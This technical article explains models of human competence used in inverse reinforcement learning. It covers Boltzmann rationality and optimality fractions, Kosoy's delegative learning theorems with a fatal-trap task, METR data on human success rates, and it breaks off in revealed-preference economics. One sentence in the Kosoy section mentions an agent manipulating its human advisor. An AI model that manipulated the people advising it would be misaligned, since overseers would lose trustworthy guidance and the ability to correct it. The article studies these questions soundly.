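# Boltzmann noise models and optimality-fraction models of human competence

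## Two ways to say how well a person pursues a goal

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what an agent wants from what it does. An observer watches a demonstrator, usually a person, and looks for a reward function (a rule that assigns a number to each thing that can happen) under which the behaviour makes sense. IRL resembles revealed preference, where economists treat a shopper's purchases as evidence of their tastes. Biologists have used IRL to study animal behaviour, and engineers use it to teach machines tasks whose aims are hard to write down.

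Inferring what a person wants from their behaviour is difficult mainly because behaviour also reflects skill. A person who walks to work by a long route through a park may be in a hurry and bad at finding the way, or may know every street and like trees. An observer who assumes perfect skill must conclude that the walker likes the park, while one who allows for error can consider both explanations. Every IRL method therefore assumes something about how behaviour depends on reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this assumption the behavioural model. They point out that a complete account of how behaviour depends on reward would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science and behavioural psychology, so any model simple enough to use will be wrong to some degree.

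Learning a person's skill and goal together from the same behaviour does not remove the difficulty, because a person who pursues a goal perfectly acts exactly like someone who has the opposite goal and fails at it as badly as possible. Skalse and Abate cite impossibility theorems that Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved for this joint problem in 2018. The theorems show that degenerate solutions are always available to a learner that favours simple explanations.

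Two families of behavioural model represent imperfect skill with a single number. Boltzmann models apply the number to individual choices and describe a person who takes better actions more often than worse ones. Optimality-fraction models apply it to the overall result and describe a person who obtains a large share of the available utility.

### Policies, action values and regret

Both families of models describe a task in the same way. At each step the person is in some state and takes an action, which yields a reward and leads, possibly at random, to a new state. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The utility of a policy is the expected total reward from following it, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight.

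The action value Q\*(s,a) is the total utility expected from taking action a in situation s and acting optimally afterwards. It satisfies the equation

Q\*(s,a) = expected value of [ r + γ · max Q\*(s′,a′) ],

where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. The words "acting optimally afterwards" matter, because Q\* gives the value of an action to somebody who will make no further mistakes.

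The horizon is the number of steps over which the consequences of a choice count. Regret is the best attainable utility minus the utility the person achieved. The baseline is the behaviour that counts as zero competence, such as choosing at random or doing nothing.

### The Boltzmann model

Under the Boltzmann model, a person picks each action with probability proportional to the exponential of β times its value:

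P(a | s) = exp(β Q\*(s,a)) / Σ exp(β Q\*(s,a′)),

with the sum running over all available actions. The number β is the rationality parameter. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows towards infinity the person takes only the best action. Some authors work with the temperature, 1/β, and many use the names "softmax" or "noisily rational" for the same model.

The formula descends from the choice theory that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce published in 1959. Under Luce's axiom, the odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on what other options are available. If a diner picks soup twice as often as salad, adding a sandwich to the menu may lower both shares but must leave their ratio at two to one. It follows that each option has a fixed positive weight, and its probability is its weight divided by the sum of the weights on the menu. Writing each weight as exp(β × value) gives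 the Boltzmann model, in which the odds between two actions depend only on the difference in their values. Checking the axiom directly with Luce's original characterization requires choices from every possible menu, which *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule* describes as often infeasible in experiments and surveys.

Researchers began using the model in IRL in the 2000s. In 2007, Ramachandran and Amir's *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* inferred a probability distribution over reward functions from an expert's actions. It used the Boltzmann formula to calculate the probability of those actions under each candidate reward function, then used Bayes' theorem to combine these probabilities with prior beliefs about the reward. A year later, *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, derived a similar exponential form for a distribution over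 whole sequences of decisions. It used the principle of maximum entropy, which is to choose the most random distribution that agrees with the known facts.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, treat maximum-entropy IRL as equivalent to assuming a Boltzmann-rational person. Skalse and Abate rightly distinguish the two for tasks with several steps. Their Boltzmann model uses Q\*, which assumes the person makes no later errors. The maximum-causal-entropy model replaces Q\* with a "soft" value that also rewards later randomness, and so favours plans that leave room for error. Their example is a traveller choosing between a direct train and a slightly faster route with several connections. A traveller who might miss a connection does well to take the direct train. The soft value can reflect this, and can even make the action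 with the lower Q\* more likely. The two models are equivalent for a single decision with no later steps.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) applies the same formula beyond demonstrations, to comparisons, physical corrections, spoken instructions and the use of an off switch. A person who switches a robot off has chosen to have it stand still rather than carry on, and the formula turns that choice into evidence about the reward.

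### The optimality-fraction model

The optimality fraction compares what a person achieved with what was possible:

optimality fraction = (utility achieved − baseline utility) / (best attainable utility − baseline utility).

The optimality fraction equals 1 for a person who does as well as anyone could and 0 for a person who does no better than the baseline. An optimality-fraction model assumes that the person's policy reaches at least a stated value, such as 0.9. It assumes nothing about individual actions, so the shortfall may come from many small slips, one rare disaster, or a fixed habit that is slightly wrong every time.

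The same idea has an absolute form. A policy is ε-optimal if its regret is at most ε, measured in units of utility. Converting between the two takes one line:

ε = (1 − fraction) × (best attainable utility − baseline utility).

The factor on the right is the size of the stakes, which usually grows with the horizon. Somebody who loses 0.4 on each of a hundred identical and separate decisions has a total regret of 40 but the same optimality fraction as for one decision. A bound on ε therefore means little unless we know how long the task is.

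This second family has no settled name. Depending on the field, its members are called ε-optimal, near-rational or bounded-suboptimality models. In *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011) present one as an alternative to the Boltzmann model. They first develop a version of IRL with a softmax policy, then call such a parametric form "rather awkward and hard to justify". In their alternative, the observer states a prior belief about how far the demonstrated policy falls short of optimal, for example that small shortfalls are exponentially more likely than large ones. For each possible shortfall ε, the observer considers every reward function under which the policy would be ε-optimal, weighting each by its prior probability.

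Their version of ε-optimality is stricter than a bound on regret from the starting point, because the loss must stay under ε from every state, including states the person may never reach. A commuter who always takes the right train but would choose a bad route if it were cancelled could have no regret on an ordinary day and still not meet this definition.

### Anna and Ben

A single decision with known values shows how the two models relate. Two people choose many times among three options worth 10, 9 and 0. Anna takes the best option 60% of the time and the second-best 40%. Ben takes the best option 96% of the time and the worthless one 4%. Anna's average is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 9 = 9.6 and Ben's is 0.96 × 10 = 9.6, so both have a regret of 0.4 per choice. If zero competence means always taking the worthless option, the baseline utility is 0 and both have an optimality fraction of 0.96.

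To place them on the Boltzmann scale, an observer needs a way of estimating β. The usual one is maximum likelihood: find the β that gives the highest probability to the choices the person made. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2023), use this method after asking people to pursue a reward that the experimenters have set, so that the values are known. For n choices c₁, …, cₙ the logarithm of the likelihood is

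L(β) = β Σ v(cᵢ) − n log Σ exp(β v(a)),

where v is the value of an option, the first sum runs over the choices made and the second over the options available. The derivative of the first term with respect to β is n times the average value the person obtained. The derivative of the second term is n times the average value that the Boltzmann model predicts at that β. At the maximum the two must cancel, so

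observed average value = average value predicted by the model.

The predicted average increases with β unless all the options are equally good. It is 6.33 at β = 0, where each option has a one-in-three chance, and approaches 10 as β goes to infinity. Exactly one β, about 0.53, therefore gives an average of 9.6. Anna and Ben both get this β because the calculation uses only their averages.

| | Option worth 10 | Option worth 9 | Option worth 0 | Average value |
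|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 60% | 40% | 0% | 9.6 |
| Ben | 96% | 0% | 4% | 9.6 |
| Boltzmann model, β ≈ 0.53 | 63% | 37% | 0.3% | 9.6 |

The predictions describe Anna well and Ben badly. Ben chooses the worst option about thirteen times as often as the model predicts, and he never chooses the middle option, which the model predicts for more than a third of his decisions. The probability that a true Boltzmann chooser with this β would avoid the middle option a hundred times in a row is about one in 10²⁰. The size of the likelihood doesn't reveal this mismatch, because the formula gives a hundred choices by Ben the same probability as a hundred by Anna. To detect it, an observer has to compare the predicted frequencies with the actual ones.

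In a single decision with known values, the two models rank people identically, because a higher average value means both a higher fraction and a higher β. Only the Boltzmann model predicts how often a person takes each action.

This also means that a fitted β measures loss more than randomness. Suppose Clara takes the option worth 9 every time. Her behaviour contains no noise, but her average of 9 gives her an optimality fraction of 0.90 and a β of about 0.22, well below Anna's and Ben's.

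Jeon and colleagues reach the same correspondence from the opposite direction. They start from a person who "satisfices", Herbert Simon's term for settling for a good enough result, and represent this as an expected reward exactly ε below the maximum. Of the many patterns of choice that meet this condition, the Boltzmann distribution has the greatest entropy, and each ε corresponds to exactly one β. The equation that determines β is the same one used for Anna and Ben.

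They conclude that satisficing and Boltzmann rationality are equivalent. The parameters ε and β can be converted into each other, but the claim is too strong as a description of people. Ben, for example, satisfies the condition with ε = 0.4 and is nothing like a Boltzmann chooser. The argument from one model to the other relies on the maximum-entropy principle, which is sensible for an observer who knows only the average but is no longer justified once the observer has seen the individual choices.

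In tasks of many steps even the agreement about ranking can fail, most plainly where a single error is fatal.

### When the values are unknown

An observer doing IRL does not know that the options are worth 10, 9 and 0 and has to infer their values, which creates a different problem for each model.

The Boltzmann model has a problem of scale because values appear in its formula only multiplied by β. Doubling the options' values to 20, 18 and 0 and halving β would leave every predicted frequency the same, so we can't distinguish a careful person with mild preferences from a careless person with strong ones, however many choices we observe. Economists met the same problem with this formula, which they call the logit model. Bierlaire notes in *Derivation of the logit model* that data identify only the product of the scale parameter and the utility coefficients, so analysts commonly set the scale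 to 1.

Many IRL researchers have done the same. Ghosal and colleagues list earlier works that leave β out, which amounts to setting it to 1, and others that fix it by rule of thumb. The practice carried over to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains AI models on people's comparisons between outputs. According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), standard methods still treat β as one fixed number for the overall noisiness of the feedback.

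How much a wrong β matters depends on how the inferred reward is used. Skalse and Abate prove that if the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational, an error in β only rescales the inferred reward, which still ranks all policies correctly, at least in the environment where the observer learned it. Few other errors have so little effect. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) shows that the Boltzmann model is robust to any error in β but not to even the smallest error in the discount factor.

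The tolerance for errors in β depends on the reward's scale being free to adjust. It ends when something else fixes the scale, such as a limit on the size of rewards or a second source of evidence about the same reward. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf fix it by requiring the rewards of all states to sum to 1, and cite the clean separation of reward from β as an advantage. If two demonstrators are known to share one reward, their behavior reveals the ratio of their β values, but not the absolute level of either.

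Doubling every reward leaves the optimality fraction unchanged, because the numerator and the denominator both double, so Anna stays at 0.96. The absolute form, ε-optimality, does depend on the scale of the rewards. If the options were worth 0.10, 0.09 and 0, a person who always took the worthless one would have a regret of only 0.1 and would count as 0.4-optimal. An observer who assumes ε-optimality and places no limit on the size of rewards can therefore explain any behaviour by supposing that the differences in reward were very small. In the extreme case, the reward is the same everywhere and all behaviour is optimal, as *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out. Regret is then zero for everyone, and the optimality fraction becomes zero divided by zero, so an observer who uses the fraction has to exclude such rewards at the start.

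The two models also lead to different conclusions about what Anna and Ben want. An observer who applies the Boltzmann model ranks the options by how often the person chooses them. For Anna this gives the right order, with the option worth 10 first and the worthless option last. For Ben it gives the best option first, the worthless option second and the option worth 9 last, because Ben sometimes takes the worthless option and never takes the one worth 9. Both rankings put the best option first, and a theorem of Skalse and Abate explains why. Apart from technicalities about actions with zero probability, the Boltzmann model leads to a reward with the correct optimal policies as long as the person takes the best actions most often in every state. The theorem does not guarantee the order of the other options.

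An optimality-fraction model gives the observer a feasible reward set, which contains all the reward functions that fit the behaviour. Suppose the observer knows that each person achieves an optimality fraction of 0.96 and takes the baseline to be the worst option, whichever that is. On a scale where the best option is worth 1 and the worst 0, Anna's choices imply that both of the options she uses are worth at least 0.9 and that the one she avoids is the worst. They don't show which of the two she prefers. Ben's choices imply that his favourite is worth at least 0.958 but put almost no limits on the values of the other two. Both sets contain the true values. The observer avoids the mistake about Ben's second choice but gets a less precise answer about Anna.

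The fraction's weak point is its baseline. If zero competence means choosing at random, the baseline utility in the example is 6.33 instead of 0, and Anna's average of 9.6 gives a fraction of 0.89 instead of 0.96. Within one task, any baseline below the best attainable utility ranks people in the same order. Between tasks, changing the baseline can reverse the order. Suppose someone averages 9.5 in a second decision with options worth 10, 0 and 0. Measured from the worst option, that person scores 0.95, below Anna's 0.96. Measured from random choice, the score is about 0.93, above Anna's 0.89, because random choice does worse in the second decision and leaves more room for improvement.

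The baseline also has to be a behaviour rather than a fixed number. Adding 100 to the value of every option changes neither the decision nor β, but it would raise a fraction with a baseline of zero from 0.96 to 0.996. If the baseline is taking the worst option, its utility also rises by 100 and the fraction stays at 0.96. When the reward is unknown, the observer must recalculate the baseline behaviour's utility for each candidate reward, so the choice of baseline affects both the person's score and which rewards are in the feasible set.

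## A long task with one fatal move: Kosoy's softmax advisor

At each step of a T-step task, a person can either work, which earns one unit of reward, or take a fatal action, which earns nothing and ends all reward for the rest of the task. The fatal action leads to a trap, a state the person cannot leave and in which most of the attainable utility is lost. A climber crossing a glacier is in roughly this position. Nobody who understands the task has any reason to take the fatal action, so taking it is always an error. A model of competence has to predict how often and when people make that error.

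With n steps left, including the current one, working has an action value Q\* of n and the fatal action has a Q\* of 0, so taking the fatal action loses n units. In a 100-step task, the loss is 100 at the first step and 1 at the last.

### Adding up losses along the way

In a single decision, regret is the value of the best option minus the value of the option chosen. In a long task we can make the same subtraction at every step, and the results add up to the total regret. If V\*(s) is the highest action value available in state s, then

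regret = expected value of Σ [ V\*(sₜ) − Q\*(sₜ,aₜ) ],

where the sum runs over the steps the person goes through. This is the performance-difference identity. Its proof is a cancellation. Q\*(sₜ,aₜ) is the expected value of the immediate reward plus V\*(sₜ₊₁), so each bracket is on average V\*(sₜ) − V\*(sₜ₊₁) minus the reward at that step. When we add the brackets, all the V\* terms cancel except the first. What remains is the best attainable utility minus the utility achieved.

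In the trap task, working adds nothing to the sum, and a fatal slip adds the number of steps left. Steps after the slip add nothing, because there is nothing more to lose. Someone who slips at the first of 100 steps in one run out of ten, and otherwise works perfectly, has a regret of 0.1 × 100 = 10.

### One β and two task lengths

The Boltzmann model can't predict anything about this task without a unit of value. An observer who infers rewards from a single task can usually leave the unit unspecified, because an error in β only rescales the inferred rewards. The unit matters when the observer uses the β from one task in another.

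One convention scales utility so that the best attainable total is 1, which makes each unit of reward worth 1/T. The chance of the fatal action with n steps left is then

P(fatal) = 1 / (1 + exp(β n/T)).

With β = 5 and T = 100, the chance of taking the fatal action is about 0.7% on the first step. Less is at stake as the task goes on, so the chance rises to 7.6% with 50 steps left and nearly 49% on the last step. Multiplying the chances of surviving each step gives a chance of about 24% of still being safe after 50 steps. On average, such people collect 36 of the 100 units. If zero competence means taking the fatal action at once, their optimality fraction is 0.36.

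With T = 1,000, the chance of making the fatal move is still 0.7% on the first step and about 7.6% halfway through, but the person has ten times as many opportunities to make it. Only about 4 people in 10 million are still safe after 500 steps.

The other convention leaves rewards in their original units. A person with β = 5 on the scaled version of the 100-step task has a β of 0.05 per unit of reward. With the same β per unit on the 1,000-step task, making the fatal move at the first step loses 1,000 units and has a probability of about 2 in 10²². Only about 3 people in 10 billion make the fatal move in the first half of the task.

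| | Chance of the fatal action on the first step | Still safe halfway | Optimality fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 100, either convention | 0.7% | 24% | 0.36 |
| T = 1,000, utility scaled to between 0 and 1 | 0.7% | 4 in 10 million | 0.10 |
| T = 1,000, rewards in original units | 2 in 10²² | all but 3 in 10 billion | 0.93 |

The two conventions predict the same behavior on the short task but very different behavior on the long one, because they make different assumptions about how care grows with the stakes. Under the scaled convention, a person takes no more care over a slip that loses 1,000 rewards than over one that loses 100. Under the unscaled convention, every extra unit at stake cuts the odds of a slip by the same factor, which makes people almost infallible early in long tasks. Neither looks right as a general description. Applied to accidents, for example, the unscaled version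 implies that young drivers are the safest because they have the most years to lose, and they are not.

Holding the optimality fraction fixed gives a third answer, which lies between these two. When T is large compared with β, and β itself is fairly large, the share of utility lost in this task is approximately

share lost ≈ [ ln(T/β) + 0.58 ] / β,

with β on the scaled convention. To reach a fraction of 0.9, a person needs a β of about 21 when T = 100 and about 38 when T = 1,000. In original units those are 0.21 and 0.038 per unit of reward. An observer who assumes that people achieve 90% of what they could, whatever the length of the task, is therefore assuming that care grows with the stakes, but less than proportionally.

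### Delegating to an advisor

The central condition in a theorem by the AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy specifies how fast care has to grow. *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2017) considers an agent that knows neither the rules of its environment nor the reward it should pursue. At any step the agent can act for itself or delegate to an advisor, who knows both. When the agent delegates, it sees which action the advisor takes. The advisor is the demonstrator here, and the agent must learn from the advisor's choices what the reward is and which actions are traps.

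Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a reward n steps in the future has a weight proportional to exp(−n/t). The number t sets how far ahead consequences count, so it plays the part of T in the trap task. The weights add up to 1, which puts total utility on a scale from 0 to 1. An advisor is strictly β-rational if, after every possible history h and for every action a,

P(a | h) ≤ exp( −β [ V\*(h) − Q\*(h,a) ] ) × P(likeliest action | h).

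Under this condition, the more an action loses, the less likely it must be relative to the advisor's most likely action. A Boltzmann chooser satisfies the condition with equality. Because the condition is an inequality, it also covers advisors who are more careful than the Boltzmann model predicts, including a perfect one. It rules out an advisor whose most likely action is wrong, because when that action is put on both sides, the inequality holds only if the action loses nothing.

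The theorem concerns an agent with a countable list of hypotheses, each specifying an environment, a reward function and an advisor. If the true hypothesis is on the list and the advisor's β grows faster than t^(2/3), the share of attainable utility that the agent loses shrinks to zero as t grows. This guarantee holds for an agent that starts with a prior probability for every hypothesis and acts optimally on its beliefs.

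A fixed β on the scaled convention (the second row of the table) fails the condition. A fixed β in original units easily meets it, because it grows in proportion to t when converted to the scaled convention. Kosoy makes the same comparison for a world where the reward depends only on the latest action and observation. In that world, an advisor who applies softmax with a constant parameter to the next reward has a β proportional to t, which is more than the theorem requires.

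### Where the two-thirds comes from

The proof constructs an agent that calculates each action's expected loss at each step, given its current beliefs. If any action's expected loss is below a threshold, the agent takes the action with the smallest expected loss; otherwise, it delegates. In a comment on the post, a reader explains the exponent by writing the threshold as t^(−1/x)/β and asking which x is best.

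Acting alone loses at most the threshold on each step. About t steps carry significant weight, so the total loss is at most around t × t^(−1/x)/β = t^(1−1/x)/β.

The loss from delegating depends on how badly the advisor errs and how often the agent asks. An action that loses an amount L has a probability of at most exp(−βL), so it contributes at most L exp(−βL) to the advisor's average loss. This product is largest at L = 1/β, where it equals about 0.37/β. Even a very large mistake can't contribute more than this, because it is so unlikely. The average loss per delegation is therefore at most a constant divided by β.

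The number of delegations is limited because the agent learns from each one. The agent delegates only when every action has a high expected loss under its current mixture of hypotheses, which means the best action differs between hypotheses. A β-rational advisor behaves differently under such hypotheses, so its choice is evidence about which of them is true. The proof shows that each delegation yields information of at least the order of (β × threshold)², or t^(−2/x). With a finite number of hypotheses, the amount to learn is fixed, so the agent delegates at most about t^(2/x) times, for a total loss of t^(2/x)/β.

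A higher threshold means fewer delegations but allows larger losses when the agent acts alone. The losses from delegating and from acting alone grow at the same rate when 1 − 1/x = 2/x, which gives x = 3. Both are then of order t^(2/3)/β, and they vanish only if β grows faster than t^(2/3). The proof ends by adding up these losses with the discounted performance-difference identity.

Avoiding the trap requires much less than this. By the formula for the share lost, a person acting alone in the two-action trap task loses a vanishing share of utility as long as β grows faster than the logarithm of T. The two-thirds power is needed for learning from someone whose small preferences are hard to detect.

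### How a softmax advisor avoids traps

Kosoy illustrates the condition with a world of three actions. Action 0 leads to a trap with no further reward, action 1 earns nothing and does no harm, and action 2 earns one unit. Suppose t = 1,000 and β = 100, which is t^(2/3). Taking action 1 for one step loses about a thousandth of total utility, so the advisor prefers action 2 to action 1 by a factor of only exp(0.1), or about 52.5% to 47.5%. Action 0 loses everything, so its probability is on the order of exp(−100).

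Left alone, this advisor never makes the fatal move but wastes nearly half the time. If the agent's hypotheses are the six ways of assigning the three roles to the three actions, it delegates at first to see which action the advisor chooses most often. The advisor prefers that action only slightly, but the agent then repeats it forever, so it gets nearly all of the attainable utility.

The theorem describes a limit that is still far off at t = 1,000. An observer would need well over a thousand choices to distinguish a 52.5% preference from an even split with reasonable confidence, which is more than the horizon allows. The example works in practice only for a longer horizon or a larger β.

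A commenter on the post doubted that the guarantee was possible. A softmax advisor takes every action with positive probability, including the fatal one, so an agent that relies on it will fall into the trap with positive probability, and its regret should then grow in proportion to time.

Kosoy replied that this argument holds for a single fixed policy judged over longer and longer periods. If the policy has a probability p of entering the trap, its regret over t steps is at least proportional to p × t. Her theorem concerns a family of policies, one for each t, for both the agent and the advisor. The probability p(t) of entering the trap goes to zero as t grows, so p(t) × t grows more slowly than t.

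The reply is correct, but it replaces a mathematical difficulty with a psychological one. The advisor for t = 1,000,000 is more careful than the advisor for t = 1,000, and the theorem assumes this extra care without explaining where it comes from. In the original post, Kosoy calls the assumption about the advisor unrealistically strong.

Two extensions relax other parts of the set-up. In the first, the advisor has uncertain beliefs about the environment instead of full knowledge, and the agent eventually does as well as anyone could with those beliefs. But if the same action is a trap in one possible world and essential in another, and no observation can distinguish the worlds beforehand, no method can guarantee a good result in both.

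The second extension allows for corruption, such as when somebody sabotages the channel between the advisor and the agent, or when the agent manipulates the advisor. Before corruption happens, the advisor must avoid it as if the agent would do its worst afterward. Kosoy considers this requirement too strong as well, since by the time corruption happens the agent may have learned enough to continue without the advisor.

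### An advisor who is merely sane

A follow-up post, *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (Kosoy, 2017), replaces the condition on β with a weaker one. It requires only that the advisor never take a catastrophic action and that, in every situation, it take some nearly optimal action with probability greater than a fixed ε. An action is catastrophic if the share of utility it loses stays above some fixed amount however long the horizon becomes.

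In the three-action world, a sane advisor never takes action 0 and sometimes takes action 2. With ε = 0.01, an advisor who works on 2% of steps and idles on the rest is sane, even though their optimality fraction is 0.02. The Boltzmann model cannot describe this advisor, because it makes the most valuable action the most likely one, and the advisor's most frequent action, idling, is worthless. A bound on the optimality fraction doesn't capture sanity either, because a fraction of 0.9 is compatible with a 10% chance of catastrophe, which a sane advisor never risks.

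The main drawback of the weaker condition is that the agent must be able to observe the reward directly. If the advisor idles 98% of the time, its choices don't show that working is better. The agent can still learn from the advisor which actions are safe, since a sane advisor takes no others, and then use the reward to find out which of those are better. This is no longer IRL, because the agent doesn't have to infer what the advisor wants.

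Learning is also slower. The bound on total regret over n steps grows as n^(3/4), compared with n^(2/3) for the β-rational advisor. Ignoring constants, the bounds over 10,000 steps are 1,000 and about 460, respectively. The proof covers only finite Markov decision processes, which have finitely many states and whose next state depends only on the current state and action. The earlier theorem had neither restriction.

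A commenter objected that the result seemed to apply only to ergodic processes, in which every state can be reached from every other. That would exclude traps and make the theorem pointless. The objection seems mistaken, because the passage the commenter quotes discards only states that can't be reached from the starting point, which doesn't exclude traps the agent might fall into.

A more serious limitation is that a sane advisor must never make a fatal mistake. Kosoy acknowledges that this is unrealistic for humans. The requirement also makes the framework unsuitable for the purpose she cares about most, using AI to prevent catastrophes, because the advisor must already be able to avoid every catastrophe unaided.

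### The optimality fraction on the same task

An optimality-fraction model makes no assumption about how care grows with the stakes, but it also predicts very little about the trap. In the 100-step task with Kosoy's harmless idle action added, a score of 0.9 fits a person who has a 10% chance of ruin at the first step and is otherwise perfect. It also fits a person who idles for ten steps, such as a learner who wastes only the first ten, and one who works for 90 steps and then always takes the fatal action. The performance-difference identity gives a total of 10 in each case (0.1 × 100, 10 × 1 and 1 × 10).

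In a single decision, the optimality fraction and the fitted β at least rank people in the same order. In the trap task they can disagree. Maximum likelihood now chooses the β for which

total loss along the observed paths = total loss the model predicts in the same states.

By the identity, the left-hand side equals the person's regret on average. The right-hand side depends on which states the person visited, and people who make different mistakes visit different states.

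Suppose Dora and Emil each do the 100-step task a hundred times, with only the working and fatal actions available. Dora takes the fatal action at the first step in ten runs and completes the other ninety perfectly. Emil always works for 92 steps and then takes the fatal action. Emil has the higher optimality fraction, 0.92 against 0.90, but with utility scaled to between 0 and 1, Dora's fitted β is about 27 and Emil's about 24. The Boltzmann model predicts most slips in the closing steps, where they lose little utility. Dora completes those steps without a slip in ninety runs, which is strong evidence for a high β, while Emil never reaches the last few.

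Dora's fitted model is also wrong about how often she falls into the trap and when. It puts her chance of falling in at the first step at less than 2 in a trillion, when the true chance is one in ten. It predicts that about 93% of her runs will end in the trap, nearly all of them near the finish, when only 10% do.

The fraction avoids these errors but can take a lot of data to measure. If every run is all or nothing, an observer who wants to tell a success rate of 0.9 from one of 0.8 needs about

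(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.8)² ≈ 196

runs in each group. The two numbers in the first bracket correspond to the usual standards of a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. At 100 steps a run, this comes to nearly 20,000 steps per group.

The Boltzmann model treats every action as data. By the same formula, telling a person who works on 90% of steps from one who works on 80% takes about 200 actions, or two runs. It takes fewer runs partly because of the kind of mistake involved. If people's only mistakes are scattered idle steps, the score for one run already averages a hundred small outcomes, so an observer can also tell fractions of 0.9 and 0.8 apart with about two runs.

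Measuring the frequency of a rare disaster takes 200 runs. The Boltzmann model avoids this by calculating the frequency of disasters from the frequency of small slips. If a person prefers working to idling by nine to one, the model implies that working is 9ⁿ times as likely as the fatal action with n steps left. With ten steps left, that is about 3.5 billion to one. The observer can calculate this figure without seeing the person make a fatal mistake, but it is only as accurate as the formula.

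### Do human failures build up like independent slips?

The simplest way to test such an extrapolation is to see how people's success rates fall as tasks get longer. Suppose a task gives a reward only if the person finishes it without a serious mistake. A mistake at any step then loses the whole reward, so a Boltzmann chooser with a fixed β, on the scaled convention, has the same chance of ruin at each step. The success rate falls exponentially with length, so doubling the length squares it. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that AI agents follow this pattern, which he called a constant hazard rate, and found that it described their results on a set of software tasks about as well as the more complicated curve in use.

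The tasks and the human data come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 800 timed attempts by professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts at tasks that take seconds, and in 286 of 558 attempts at tasks that take from a minute to many hours.

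Human success fell more slowly with task length than it would if slips were independent. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. With a constant hazard rate, they would then succeed 25% of the time at three hours, 6% at six and 0.4% at twelve, but the observed rate at twelve hours was still above 20%. The discrepancy is larger than Ord's essay suggests, because he halves the predicted rate at each doubling of length instead of squaring it, which gives 12.5% at six hours and 6.25% at twelve. A later reanalysis, *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, gives a similar observed figure from the curve fitted to the human data, 22% at sixteen hours.

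We can express the gap as a change in β. If each minute is one step, a 50% success rate over 90 minutes corresponds to a β of about 4.9, and a 20% rate over twelve hours to about 6.1. Taken at face value, these figures mean that people were somewhat more careful per minute on tasks eight times as long. If β had grown with task length at Kosoy's two-thirds power, it would have quadrupled.

There are good reasons not to take it at face value. Ord offers two explanations for the slow decline. People may notice and repair earlier mistakes, in which case most slips aren't fatal. Or the curve may mix people of different ability. Suppose half of the people have a 90% chance of getting through each hour and a half of a task, and the other half have a 10% chance. Together they succeed 50% of the time at an hour and a half and about 22% at twelve hours, although each person has a constant hazard. The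 weaker group almost never succeeds at long tasks, so the curve for those tasks reflects the stronger group.

In February 2026, Ord withdrew the constant-hazard hypothesis for AI agents too, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A new analysis of the same data had used the Weibull distribution, which adds a parameter k for how the hazard changes with length. Doubling the length raises the success rate to the power 2ᵏ, so k = 1 gives the squaring of the constant-hazard model. The estimates of k were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans. At 0.37, doubling the length raises the success rate only to the power 1.3. If two people or systems have the same success rate on tasks of middling length, the one with the lower k does better on very long tasks and worse on very short ones.

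The data compare tasks of different lengths and do not follow the risk of failure from minute to minute within a task, despite the title of Ord's essay. Ord had pointed out in 2025 that the estimated hazard would also decline if the hazard were constant within each task but lower in some tasks than in others. Averaging over such tasks has the same effect as mixing people of different ability.

The way METR collected the human data distorts it further. Kwa and colleagues designed the payments to obtain successful runs, which gave people a reason to guess quickly or give up early and move on to a task that would earn them more. Other failures seemed to come from boredom, interruptions or a lack of the right expertise. METR paid people for up to eight hours per task, and Kwa and colleagues would have expected a 50% success rate at about that length. They regard the measured figure of an hour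 and a half as artificially low. An observer who fits a β to people's decisions to quit for better pay, as if those decisions were slips, would underestimate how competent people are.

The task lengths are also uncertain, because METR calculated them from successful attempts only. On longer tasks, where often fewer than half the attempts succeeded, this leaves out slower people and makes the tasks look shorter than they are. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that a later version of the task set typically had about four human attempts per task. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable human time and used an expert's estimate instead.

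With so few attempts per task, it is hard to tell whether people fail at random or consistently on particular tasks. AI agents can repeat a task many times, and their failures cluster on particular tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If human failures cluster the same way, much of what looks like random error is a lack of some particular skill, and a single β would misrepresent it.

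The data are least informative about traps. Kwa and colleagues note that very few of their tasks punish single mistakes, partly because such tasks would have made the human attempts more expensive to collect. They give chess as an example of a more punishing activity, since one blunder can greatly reduce a player's chance of winning.

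## Consumer budgets and lifetime work: how much people lose by choosing badly

METR could score its participants because it knew what each task required. An observer doesn't know a shopper's goal, and so can't directly measure how far a basket of groceries falls short of the best one. In the early 1970s, the economist Sydney Afriat proposed the critical cost efficiency index, which measures how closely a person's choices fit some goal, without the observer having to know what that goal is. The index resembles an optimality fraction, with money in place of utility.

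### A score that assumes no utility function

If somebody spends 100 on one bundle of goods when another would have cost 90, economists say that the person has revealed a preference for the bundle they bought. A person who reveals a preference for A over B and for B over C has indirectly revealed a preference for A over C. Under the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP), if a chain of such preferences shows that A is at least as good as B, the person must never buy B when A would have cost less.

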